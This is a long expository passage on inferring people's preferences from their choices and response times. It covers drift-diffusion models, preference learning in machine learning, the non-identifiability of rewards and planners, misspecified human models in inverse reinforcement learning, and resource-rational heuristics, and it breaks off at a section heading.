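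Here F_x(t) is the proportion of the person's choices of *x* made within *t* seconds, and F_y(t) is the same for *y*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, for every time limit *t*, the person must have chosen *x* within *t* seconds at least as often as *y*.

The man fails this test because each of his 40 cinema choices takes less time than any of his choices to swim. If he took equally long over both, he would pass, and swimming would have to be at least as good for him on average. Failing the test doesn't prove that he prefers the cinema, because passing is sufficient but not necessary for swimming to be at least as good.

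If they also assume that the noise is symmetric, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can rank options that a person has never compared. Suppose a woman chooses a film over a museum 75% of the time and a film over a hike 90% of the time. For each alternative, the onlooker finds the time within which she makes the fastest (1 − p)/p of her choices of the film, where p is the proportion of the time she chooses the film. That is the fastest third for the museum and the fastest ninth for the hike. If those times are 4 seconds for the museum and 2 seconds for the hike, she prefers the museum to the hike.

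These fractions come from the symmetry. The difference in value between film and museum must fall below zero exactly as often as it rises above twice its average, which is 25% of the time. She chooses fastest when the difference is above twice its average, and these choices make up a third of the times she picks the film. So 4 seconds is how long she takes when the difference is exactly twice its average, and 2 seconds is the corresponding time for the hike. Since she is slower with the museum, its average difference from the film must be smaller than the hike's. Comparing mean or median times would not be as reliable.

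### How people read each other's hesitation

People make similar inferences in conversation, such as when a friend pauses for a long time before accepting an invitation. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, compared such judgements with those of a Bayesian observer who uses the drift-diffusion model to infer people's preferences from their choices and how long they took to make them.

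In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of somebody choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50. Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points. About one participant in ten gave the highest rating regardless of the time.

Another 478 people saw the chooser take A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, then predicted a choice between B and C. The choices alone don't show which of the two the chooser prefers, but the slower decision suggests that C was closer to A in value. Participants leaned towards C by 8 points on a scale where 50 was the most confident answer. When the chooser had instead taken B over A quickly and C over A slowly, they leaned towards B by about 15 points. They were more confident, at 22 to 25 points, when the choices alone were enough to predict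 the answer.

Gates and colleagues also told participants whether the chooser was feeling careful or careless. A quick choice by a careful person should suggest an especially strong preference, and time should matter less when the person is careless. In three experiments with about 480 people each, participants inferred stronger preferences from careful choosers. But the evidence that they gave less weight to a careless person's timing was statistically significant in only one experiment, and the effect was small. In that experiment, which used text messages, only a quarter of participants reliably recognised the careless chooser as careless. People may therefore read a careless person's quick answer as more enthusiastic than it is.

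The chooser's items were unknown and the timings were planned, so participants had no true preference to infer. The experiments therefore measure how closely people's inferences match the model's. According to Gates and colleagues, people also act on such inferences when money is involved. They cite an earlier bargaining experiment in which participants changed their behaviour depending on how quickly their opponents had responded.

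### Response times in machine learning

Developers often teach a machine what people want by showing people pairs of options and recording which option they pick in each pair. The machine then looks for a reward function that explains the choices. Recommendation systems, robots and language models all learn this way. But when nearly everyone picks the same option, the choices barely show how much better it is.

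Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimate v/a for each pair by dividing the average score by the mean decision time, as in the careful woman's example. They then fit a reward function that adds up the values of an option's features. Their system has a fixed total amount of a person's time to find that person's favourite option, and slow answers use up more of it.

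The system was tested on three datasets of human choices and response times. A drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant simulated their answers to the system's questions. The system was consistently less likely to settle on the wrong option when it used decision times as well as choices. In simulations with invented preferences, decision times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

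In the tests based on human data, a system that didn't use response times did worse when it concentrated on near-ties than when it asked a broader range of questions. Choices are most informative when the person likes the options almost equally, but the system needs a rough estimate of the person's preferences to find such questions, and people take longest to answer them.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the approach to data that the system did not choose and to neural networks. For simple reward functions, they prove that the error grows exponentially as preferences get stronger if the system uses choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. Their formulas imply that, for one pair that people compare many times and a known boundary of 1, a system without response times needs only 3% more comparisons than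 a system with them when the drift is 0.2. It needs 1.8 times as many when the drift is 1, about 7 times as many when it is 2 and about 34 times as many when it is 3.

To use response times, the system must estimate the average time for each pair, and an error in that estimate could distort the inferred reward. Suppose the true drift is 1 and the true mean time is 0.76 seconds, but the system's estimate of the time is 10% too high. Dividing the average score by that estimate gives a drift of 0.91. Sawarni and colleagues correct for this using a rough first guess at the drift, multiplied by the gap between observed and estimated times. Even if the first guess is 10% too low, the corrected drift is 0.99. The remaining error depends only on the product of the two errors, so the system can tolerate moderate mistakes in both.

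But their experiments used no human response times. In the most realistic one, the options were computer-generated images from a large public dataset. An existing scoring program stood in for human taste, and a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. The results show how much the method could save if people behaved like the model.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function and the same boundary. Suppose careful people with a boundary of 2 compare landscapes and hastier people with a boundary of 1 compare portraits, and the drift is 1 in both cases. The ratio of score to time would be 0.5 for landscapes and 1 for portraits, so the method would estimate that people feel twice as strongly about portraits. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) assumes that times are often noisy and confounded by such differences, and proposes a way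 to learn from them as imperfect signs of strength of preference.

### Reading, distraction, habit and stakes

A recorded time includes reading the question and pressing a key. This extra time may matter little if it is the same for every pair. When Li and colleagues used total response times in place of decision times, their system performed about as well. Long texts are harder to handle because reading time varies from one pair to the next. In the table, raising the drift from 1 to 2 shortens the decision by only 0.28 seconds, about the time it takes to read one more word.

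Distraction adds time that has nothing to do with the options. If it occurs at random, more data will help, though it is especially damaging to a method that relies on a person's slowest decisions. Li and colleagues expect unreliable attention to be a problem with online workers, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out answers from people who weren't looking. People also speed up with practice as an experiment goes on, so their later choices can look like stronger preferences.

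Habit can make an indifferent person appear to have a strong preference. Suppose a man likes coffee and tea equally but usually orders coffee, so his evidence starts 80% of the way to the boundary for coffee. With a boundary of 1 and no drift, he orders coffee 90% of the time and takes 0.36 seconds on average. An onlooker who assumed that his evidence started at zero would infer a drift of about 1.6. The onlooker could notice the mistake by timing coffee and tea orders separately. The man takes 0.25 seconds on average to order coffee and 1.32 to order tea, whereas the simple model predicts the same average for both. A falling boundary can also make the less common choice slower, so this difference doesn't prove that he has a habit.

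People take longer to decide when the stakes are higher, even if the options are no harder to tell apart. Someone who used response times to judge difficulty in Bhui's second experiment would conclude that the better-paid problems were harder, when only the pay differed. For the same reason, we can learn little about which preference is stronger by comparing an hour spent choosing a flat with a minute spent choosing lunch. An observer can instead compare decisions with similar stakes, or estimate a separate boundary for each level of stakes.

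Most of the evidence comes from choices that took one to three seconds. For slower decisions, Konovalov and Krajbich warn that a long time might reflect careful reasoning instead of near-indifference. Suppose the man with two job offers spends an evening on the sums and then takes job B. We can't tell from the length of the evening whether he found the two jobs almost equal or found a pension so good that he no longer has any doubt.

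## Why the same behaviour can fit different goals

Even an onlooker who watched the man with two job offers for years, and timed every decision he made, couldn't see what the man wants or how he decides, and his behaviour depends on both. If the onlooker is wrong about how the man decides, that error will carry over into the goal the onlooker infers. The onlooker in the park made this kind of mistake by assuming that the walker could plan a long route, and so concluded that the walker liked the nearer exit. A model is misspecified if its assumptions about how people choose are wrong, and its inferences may then be wrong too.

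### One lunch, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy, or a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, p(R).

Suppose a woman can have soup or salad at her canteen, and always takes soup. At least three pairs fit.

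| How she chooses | Value of soup | Value of salad | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option she values most | 1 | 0 | Soup |
| Takes the option she values least | −1 | 0 | Soup |
| Takes soup whatever it is worth to her | Anything | Anything | Soup |

Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given the right planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Similarly, any stopping boundary is optimal under some cost of thinking.

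Watching her on more days doesn't show which explanation is right. If she takes salad on Fridays, when the soup is fish, each explanation can be extended to cover Fridays. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two more familiar ambiguities. The first is that doubling all her rewards, or adding the same constant to each, changes neither her choices nor which lunch she would rather have. The second arises when the onlooker knows that she chooses optimally but has seen her in only a few situations. Seeing her in enough others can then narrow down her goal, but when the planner is unknown, even her complete policy is not enough to identify it.

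This matters to a friend who has to order for her. Soup is right if the first row of the table is true and wrong if the second is. The friend can limit the expected loss to half the worst possible loss by tossing a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss if any reward function is possible.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, may not identify the woman's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits her behaviour also generates that behaviour, given one short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. A pair in which she does all this but wants nothing is hardly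 longer than that description, and neither is one in which she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and always takes the largest immediate reward.

A believable account of a person seems to need much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each product, since it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a believable pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour, which would make it more complex than the empty explanations. Their formal results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language in which any chosen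 pair had a very short name.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite. If we take a believable pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long as before. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting the program's running time, or requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, and conclude that neither would solve the problem.

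### How much this matters in practice

Every day, people judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An onlooker who starts out thinking that the woman is 1,000 times as likely to pick what she likes as what she dislikes will think the same after a thousand lunches. The onlooker is probably right that she likes soup, but the evidence for it didn't come from the lunches.

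Choosing between two plausible explanations is harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably misjudged how long the paper would take. But an onlooker who attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

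If two explanations of a person's behaviour imply the same action in every situation, a caterer who only wants to know how much soup to make doesn't need to know which is right. It matters when we want to help the person do better than they would on their own. In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem": given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought this problem was still wide open.

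Christiano argued that making a model of someone's behaviour more accurate leads only to perfect imitation, mistakes included. To improve on the person's choices, we need to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and we can't learn that from the model's predictive accuracy. He doubted that describing all human imperfections would be any easier than describing all human behaviour.

He did think that the problem was manageable in narrow domains, where people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. His example was driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has since described a system that inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips. It reports that the resulting recommendations improved route quality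 by 16 to 24%.

### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. If we know that people generally underestimate how long their work will take, we have good reason to think the student did too. Resource-rational analysis might go further by working out which planners are worth having, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this possibility, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for. That objection is strongest when the modeller relies on evolution to explain why people plan well. A modeller who measures how people plan in paid tasks relies less on evolution, though people may plan differently in unpaid tasks.

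We could also ask the woman whether she likes soup. Her answer is also behaviour, and it needs its own model, since people may be polite or mistaken about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change the values people report. But different things often distort an answer and a choice of lunch, so agreement between the two is useful evidence.

A modeller can also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. On its own, this doesn't rule out the perverse planner, who could seek the worst option in every task. The assumption is much more useful if the modeller already knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. If we are sure that the woman wants money, and she reliably takes $10 over $5, then she isn't choosing what she likes least. We can conclude the same about her choice of lunch, as long as she makes that choice in the same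 way.

### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases from data, instead of assuming particular ones. They simulated twelve kinds of chooser moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some choosers were optimal. Others were short-sighted, too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work, or prone to temptation, with or without foreseeing it. Each of these six types was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise.

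In most of the methods, the researchers used a neural network to model the chooser's planner and inferred the rewards from behaviour. They scored the inferred rewards by giving them to an optimal planner and measuring how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Reward, average over 12 choosers | Reward, noiseless optimal chooser | Moves predicted, noiseless optimal chooser |
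|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the chooser is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning calculation in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

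On average, learning the planner recovered more reward than assuming one, provided that the researchers added either known rewards or a near-optimal starting point. Without either, the method predicted the optimal chooser's moves best but recovered almost none of the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect. The exact calculation predicted few moves correctly but recovered nearly all of the reward. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers prediction scores, and in these grids finding the best square is often enough to recover most of the reward.

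Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner was much smaller than the loss from using an imprecise neural network. Their figures support this for noiseless choosers. But when an otherwise optimal chooser had Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7% of the reward, while the two successful learning methods recovered about 91%. Among noiseless choosers, the exact calculation did worst with the short-sighted one, recovering 87.5% of the reward compared with at least 96% for each of the others. The short-sighted chooser may never have headed for the best square because it was too far away to consider.

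The choosers were simulated, and each used the same planner across thousands of grids. The method that used known rewards was given them for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Real people may use one shortcut to plan a journey and another to plan a meal, so the results are better evidence that some such assumption is necessary than that these assumptions would work on people.

### When a small error matters

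No model of how people choose will be exactly right, and even a tiny error can matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case such an error can ruin the inference about what a person wants. Their proof covers choices on a continuous scale, such as setting a slider anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose a modeller sees a person choose 0.7. The modeller's assumptions about how people choose are right, except that people with one extreme taste are a billion times more likely than assumed to choose a point very close to 0.7. If the range of affected points is narrow enough, this error hardly changes the overall behaviour the model predicts. Yet a modeller who knew about the exception would infer the extreme taste, while one who didn't would infer something completely different.

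Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the choices that the modeller happened to see. For better-behaved cases they prove a guarantee:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ is the number (or list of numbers) that describes the person's goal, and D measures how far the modeller's predicted choices are from the person's real ones. The constant *c* depends on how well the evidence distinguishes one goal from another. Since the error on the left is squared, D must be four times smaller to halve the guaranteed limit on the typical error.

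The guarantee requires the probability of each choice to depend on the goal in a regular way. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. A strict planning budget can also break this condition by keeping the walker from ever considering the distant exit. His choice is then the same however much he values that exit, so *c* can't be above zero and the guarantee doesn't apply.

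The researchers tested the relationship in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players underestimated the chance of a slip, cared too much about the near future, misjudged the engines or were still learning. Errors in the inferred goal were consistently smaller when the model of the player was better.

Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human. As they moved their model step by step from near-optimal play towards that network, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank. This is encouraging, but every step was designed to bring the model closer to the true human. A modeller who adds the wrong bias may make the model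 worse. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the correct model of the person would identify the goal uniquely, so their results don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

### Which errors are harmless

An error in the assumed planner, however large, is harmless if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the assumed planner would with some reward function equivalent to the true one.

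If a person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 and the modeller assumes β = 1, the modeller will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change their ranking, so the error doesn't affect conclusions about which options the person prefers. It does distort comparisons between the strength of that person's preferences and somebody else's.

An error about impatience can be harmful. Suppose a man takes a reward worth 10 now over one worth 20 in two days, because he halves the value of a reward for each day of delay. He regards this as a weakness and thinks a loss of 10% a day would be about right. At that rate the later reward is worth 20 × 0.9², or 16.2, now, so waiting would be better by his own standards. A modeller who assumes he chooses at the 10% rate will infer that the later reward is worth less than 12.3 to him on arrival, and that he was right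 not to wait.

The result covers only behaviour that is possible under the assumed planner, so the modeller will not see a poor fit even if that planner is wrong. With the simulated driver who overlooked ice, the poor fit at least showed that something was wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also notes that the wrong model of behaviour still gives a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

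A known bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), give the example of someone near a hole with rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their movement doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

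Other recent work adds to what the modeller may have to infer. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), the same behaviour can also fit different beliefs about how the world works. The paper examines how much behaviour reveals about those beliefs, and which actions remain possible in new situations given the remaining uncertainty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. A newcomer to the canteen may avoid a dish because she hasn't tried it yet, even though she would love it. A model that assumes a fixed policy would count this as dislike.

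### What a planning budget leaves unexplained

A model with a planning budget can distinguish people who don't want an option from people who can't find it. If the traveller in the maze wants the orange star but can't work out the route, an assistant could offer a hint at the start, as Jacob and colleagues suggest. An assistant whose model took the blue star to be the goal would have no reason to offer one. The budget also builds in the normative assumption that people get closer to what they want when they plan further. This assumption rules out the perverse planner and makes easy choices the best guide to a person's goals.

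Modelling the cost of thinking doesn't account for mistakes that more planning would not correct. In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew it was closed might infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a model that leaves out forgetting might infer that they enjoy resetting them. Similarly, a model that ignores habit might infer that a man who usually orders coffee prefers it to tea, when he likes both equally.

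Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work loses her 1 point, and the modeller has to infer how many points finishing is worth to her. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the point she would lose. When she did the task on the last day, it treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

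### Checking an inferred goal

Before trusting a method on real people, a modeller can test whether it recovers the known goals of simulated people. If the modeller simulates the short-sighted walker far from the right exit, a model that assumes the walker plans far ahead will assign a high probability to the wrong goal. The model that allows for both kinds of planner doesn't find the correct goal from these walks either, but it gives no goal a high probability, so the modeller can see that the walks don't provide enough evidence.

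Some of the simulated people should plan in ways the method doesn't assume, unlike the maze travellers of Jacob and colleagues. To create them, the modeller can change the planner or add a bias, as Shah and colleagues did with their twelve choosers.

With real data, the modeller can fit several decision models and compare the goals they imply. If an optimal model, a limited-planning model and a model with temptation all imply the same goal, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used, though all three may share a mistake. If they imply different goals, the model that predicts best isn't necessarily right about the goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, while a model with the right goal that gets two days wrong scores 98%.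 They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which here would mean giving much more weight to day 100.

The best evidence comes from situations where the rival explanations predict different choices. Suppose the right exit is far away, and the walker keeps leaving by the left exit, which has a bakery beside it. Each column below changes one thing about his walk.

| Why he goes left | Signposts show the way to the right exit | He learns that the right exit is open | The bakery shuts | He starts from a new place, just as far from the right exit |
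|---|---|---|---|---|
| He prefers the left exit itself | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| He can't plan the longer route | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| He thinks the right exit is closed | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| The bakery tempts him | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| He goes that way out of habit | Left | Left | Left | Right |

Real tests are harder to interpret. A signpost may also suggest that the exit is open, for example, and two of the causes may act together. The modeller should therefore try the changes separately and in combination.

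Even then, if he goes right once the bakery has shut, he may have gone left before because he gave in to temptation, or simply because he wanted a pastry. The modeller could ask him the day before which exit he means to use. If he says the right and then goes left past the open bakery, the modeller still has to decide whether his plan or his detour better reflects what he wants, and watching him do the same thing again next week won't help.

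## Choosing between rational, bounded and heuristic models

To predict what people will do, or infer from their choices what they want, a modeller has to pick a model of how people choose. Rational, bounded and heuristic models often give the same prediction for a single choice, so the modeller has to vary the conditions to see where the predictions differ.

### One choice under changing conditions

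A woman is booking a hotel for one night from a list of 20. Everything she needs to know is on the screen, but she has to work out how well each hotel would suit her. Each hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to her, and judging one takes time and effort worth 2 points. She can still book any hotel she has already judged.

In a fully rational model, she takes the best of the 20 hotels, which is worth 95 points on average. This model leaves out the 40 points she would lose by judging them all. In a heuristic model, she might take the first hotel worth at least 80 points, a threshold she uses for every booking.

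In a bounded model, she stops when judging another hotel is no longer worth the cost. If the best so far is worth *r*, the chance that the next one beats it is (100 − r)/100, and when it does, it wins by (100 − r)/2 on average. One more hotel therefore improves her choice by

(100 − r)² / 200

This equals her cost of 2 when *r* is 80, so she too should take the first hotel worth at least 80. The hotel she takes is worth about 90 points, and finding it uses up about 10. The table shows how many hotels she considers on average under each model as conditions change.

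| Conditions | Fully rational | Always stops at 80 | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night, 20 hotels | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Four nights instead of one | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| In a hurry, so each hotel costs 8 points | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 hotels instead of 20 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

For a four-night stay, a better hotel is worth four times as much but takes no longer to judge, so the bounded chooser raises her level to 90. If she is in a hurry, she lowers it to 60. A longer list doesn't change her level, because it depends on what the next hotel might offer, not on how many are left.

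So a modeller can distinguish the fully rational account from the other two by lengthening the list, and can distinguish the fixed rule from the bounded account by changing the stakes or the time pressure. But few people who study heuristics think the rules are fixed. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise and fall with experience. If her aspiration level moved to 90 for the long stay and to 60 when she was in a hurry, her heuristic would be the bounded optimum.

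### Satisficing and anchoring as good stopping rules

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin showed in 2011 that satisficing is the best policy for a class of problems like the hotel list, in which learning about each option takes effort. In their experiment, the options were sums written out in words, so participants had to do arithmetic to find each one's value. Most went through the options one at a time and stopped when they found one above a certain value.

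Resource-rational modellers give a similar explanation of anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number the person has just considered. Suppose a man has to guess the boiling point of water on top of Everest. He starts from 100°C and would reach 70°C if he thought for long enough. Each step of thought closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the first step moves him 6 degrees, the second 4.8 and the sixth less than 2. If he loses 1 point for each degree of error and 2 points for each step, he should stop after five steps and answer 80. If time is short and he loses 4 points for each step, he should stop after two and answer 89. If he loses 3 points for each degree of error and 2 for each step, he should take ten steps and answer 73.

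He doesn't know how far he still has to go, or he would go straight to the answer. The best he can do is choose a number of steps that works well for questions of this kind. With five steps, he would have answered 60 if he had started from 40, so his answer depends on his starting point even though his policy is good.

In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman proposed a model of this kind that uses random adjustments instead of regular steps. In their experiments, people's estimates stayed closer to the anchor when taking longer was penalised and moved further from it when errors were, as we would expect if people choose how far to adjust. The model is less useful for anchors unrelated to the question, such as the social security digits that changed what people would pay for chocolate. It can explain why someone who starts from such a number stops adjusting too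 soon, but not why they would start there.

### Heuristics found by computer

A theorist who picks heuristics by hand may pick the ones that turn out well. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) instead used a computer to search for the best procedures, then compared them with the behaviour of 2,368 people.

In each round, a participant chose one of six gambles. One of four outcomes would occur, and the participant could see the probability of each. A grid of 24 covered cells held each gamble's payoff under each outcome. Participants could click any cell to uncover it, usually for a fee. The researchers used two levels of stakes, five fees (one of them zero) and five degrees of inequality among the probabilities, for a total of 50 conditions. Each participant played 20 rounds in one condition.

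The researchers treated the choice of clicks in every condition as a meta-level Markov decision process. These processes were too large to solve exactly, so a learning program approximated the best policy by placing the value of further clicks between the myopic value of one click and the value of knowing everything. The researchers then grouped the program's click sequences by similarity and found four strategies, two of which psychologists had not described before.

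| Strategy | What the chooser uncovers | Where the program favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Every gamble's payoff for the most probable outcome | One outcome is much more probable than the others |
| Weighted adding | Nearly everything | Clicks are free |
| Satisficing take-the-best (new) | Payoffs for the most probable outcome, until one is high enough | Clicks are expensive or the stakes low |
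| Extended satisficing take-the-best (new) | Some or all of those payoffs, then the second most probable outcome for the promising gambles | The stakes are high, or the probabilities similar |

The probabilities matter because each payoff is weighted by its probability. If one outcome has a probability of 0.85, an extra 100 points there adds 85 to a gamble's expected value, and a person can usually leave the other three outcomes covered. If all four outcomes have a probability of 0.25, the same 100 points add only 25, so looking at one row of the grid is much less useful for identifying the best gamble.

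People's clicks fell into the same four groups, and as conditions changed, their use of the strategies mostly shifted in the same way as the program's. For example, when the fee rose from 1 point to 8, they relied more on the satisficing version and less on the two strategies that look further. This is good evidence that people adapt their heuristics to the fee for information and the structure of the problem. A theory in which people rely on one heuristic for risky choice can't explain these shifts.

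But people fell well short of the optimum, earning 57.1% as many points as the program and making 3.8 fewer clicks per round on average. They also had a fifth strategy that the program never used, choosing a gamble without uncovering any payoffs. They often did this when the probabilities were similar, which was when the program uncovered payoffs beyond those for the most probable outcome. Even when clicks were free, many people left payoffs covered.

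Krueger and colleagues divided the shortfall in points among four causes. They attributed 63.0% of it to people using the wrong strategy for the round, and more than half of that to people choosing a gamble at random when looking at some of the information first would have been worthwhile. Demands on people that the program did not include, such as the effort of moving the mouse and taking in the numbers, could account for 23.0%. Carrying out the right strategy badly accounted for 7.2%, and failing to choose the best gamble given the information seen accounted for 6.8%.

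The distinction between hidden costs and wrong strategies is less certain than these figures make it look, because the researchers assumed that each click had the same hidden cost for every participant. A participant who found the task very tedious might have had good reason to gamble at random, but this method would count that as a mistake. Participants also paid the fee to get information, as in the experiments on planning by clicking, so the results are more directly about what people look up than about how they think about it afterwards.

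### How people might choose a heuristic

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people choose between heuristics by balancing accuracy against effort. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. With six gambles and four outcomes, weighted adding takes about 75 steps: 28 numbers to read, 24 multiplications, 18 additions and 5 comparisons. Take-the-best takes about 18, because the chooser finds the most probable outcome and then compares the six payoffs for that outcome.

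*Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) reports that participants behaved much as rational metareasoning predicts. They used faster heuristics under time pressure, and concentrated on the most probable outcomes when the others were much less likely. But weighing the benefits of every strategy against the time and effort it requires would usually take longer than using the most accurate one. People would also have to decide how to choose a strategy, then how to make that decision, and so on without end.

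In later theories, people therefore learn from experience which strategy works best. In the simplest, they learn how well each strategy does on average in a given setting, which works if the problems are all alike. Suppose instead that a shop's buyer compares two suppliers every morning, and the right choice is worth 10 points. On half the days, the simple ones, the offers differ mainly in price. On the other half, the complicated ones, they also differ in quality and delivery. Comparing only prices uses up 0.5 points and is right 95% of the time on simple days and 60% on complicated ones. Comparing everything uses up 2 points and is right 97% and 90% of the time.

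| Strategy | Net points, simple days | Net points, complicated days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.25 |
| Compare everything | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.35 |
| Choose between them each morning | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

A buyer who learned only how well each strategy works on average would settle on comparing everything. To do better, she has to notice what kind of day it is before choosing a strategy.

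Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to do this. In their model, a person uses visible features of a problem, such as the number of options or the spread of the probabilities, to predict how good a decision each strategy would lead to and how long it would take. They then favour the strategy with the highest

expected reward − γ × expected time

where γ is the opportunity cost of a unit of time. This is the value of computation for a whole strategy instead of one piece of thinking. The prediction comes from past experience, so making it can be quick, but a person must sometimes try a strategy they are unsure of or they will never learn when it works.

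The two kinds of theory make different predictions for mixed settings like the buyer's. Lieder and Griffiths found that people who had to sort lists learned to pick the sorting method that suited each list from limited experience. The earlier theories could not explain this. *When to use which heuristic* similarly concludes that, for choices under uncertainty, theories in which people learn averages can explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one type, but not how they switch strategies from one decision to the next. In a 2006 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, adults choosing between investments learned within minutes to rely on a single attribute when that was enough, and to combine several when it wasn't.

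If choosing a strategy itself takes effort, a person may do better with few strategies than with many. A third method for in-between days might raise the buyer's average from 8.0 to 8.2 if she always knew when to use it. But if telling three kinds of day apart took an extra 0.3 points' worth of effort each morning, she would do better without it. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, worked out how many systems are best for choices between two options and for planning problems with several steps. The answer depended on how varied the problems were and how much effort it took to choose between systems. Whenever two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate.

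That pair resembles the quick, automatic "System 1" and the slow, deliberate "System 2" of dual-process theories. The later *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) reports a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair is a system that doesn't deliberate at all and one that does. The result gives a reason why a mind might have two systems, but experiments are needed to determine whether people have two, or several that psychologists have grouped into two.

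### When ignoring information improves a prediction

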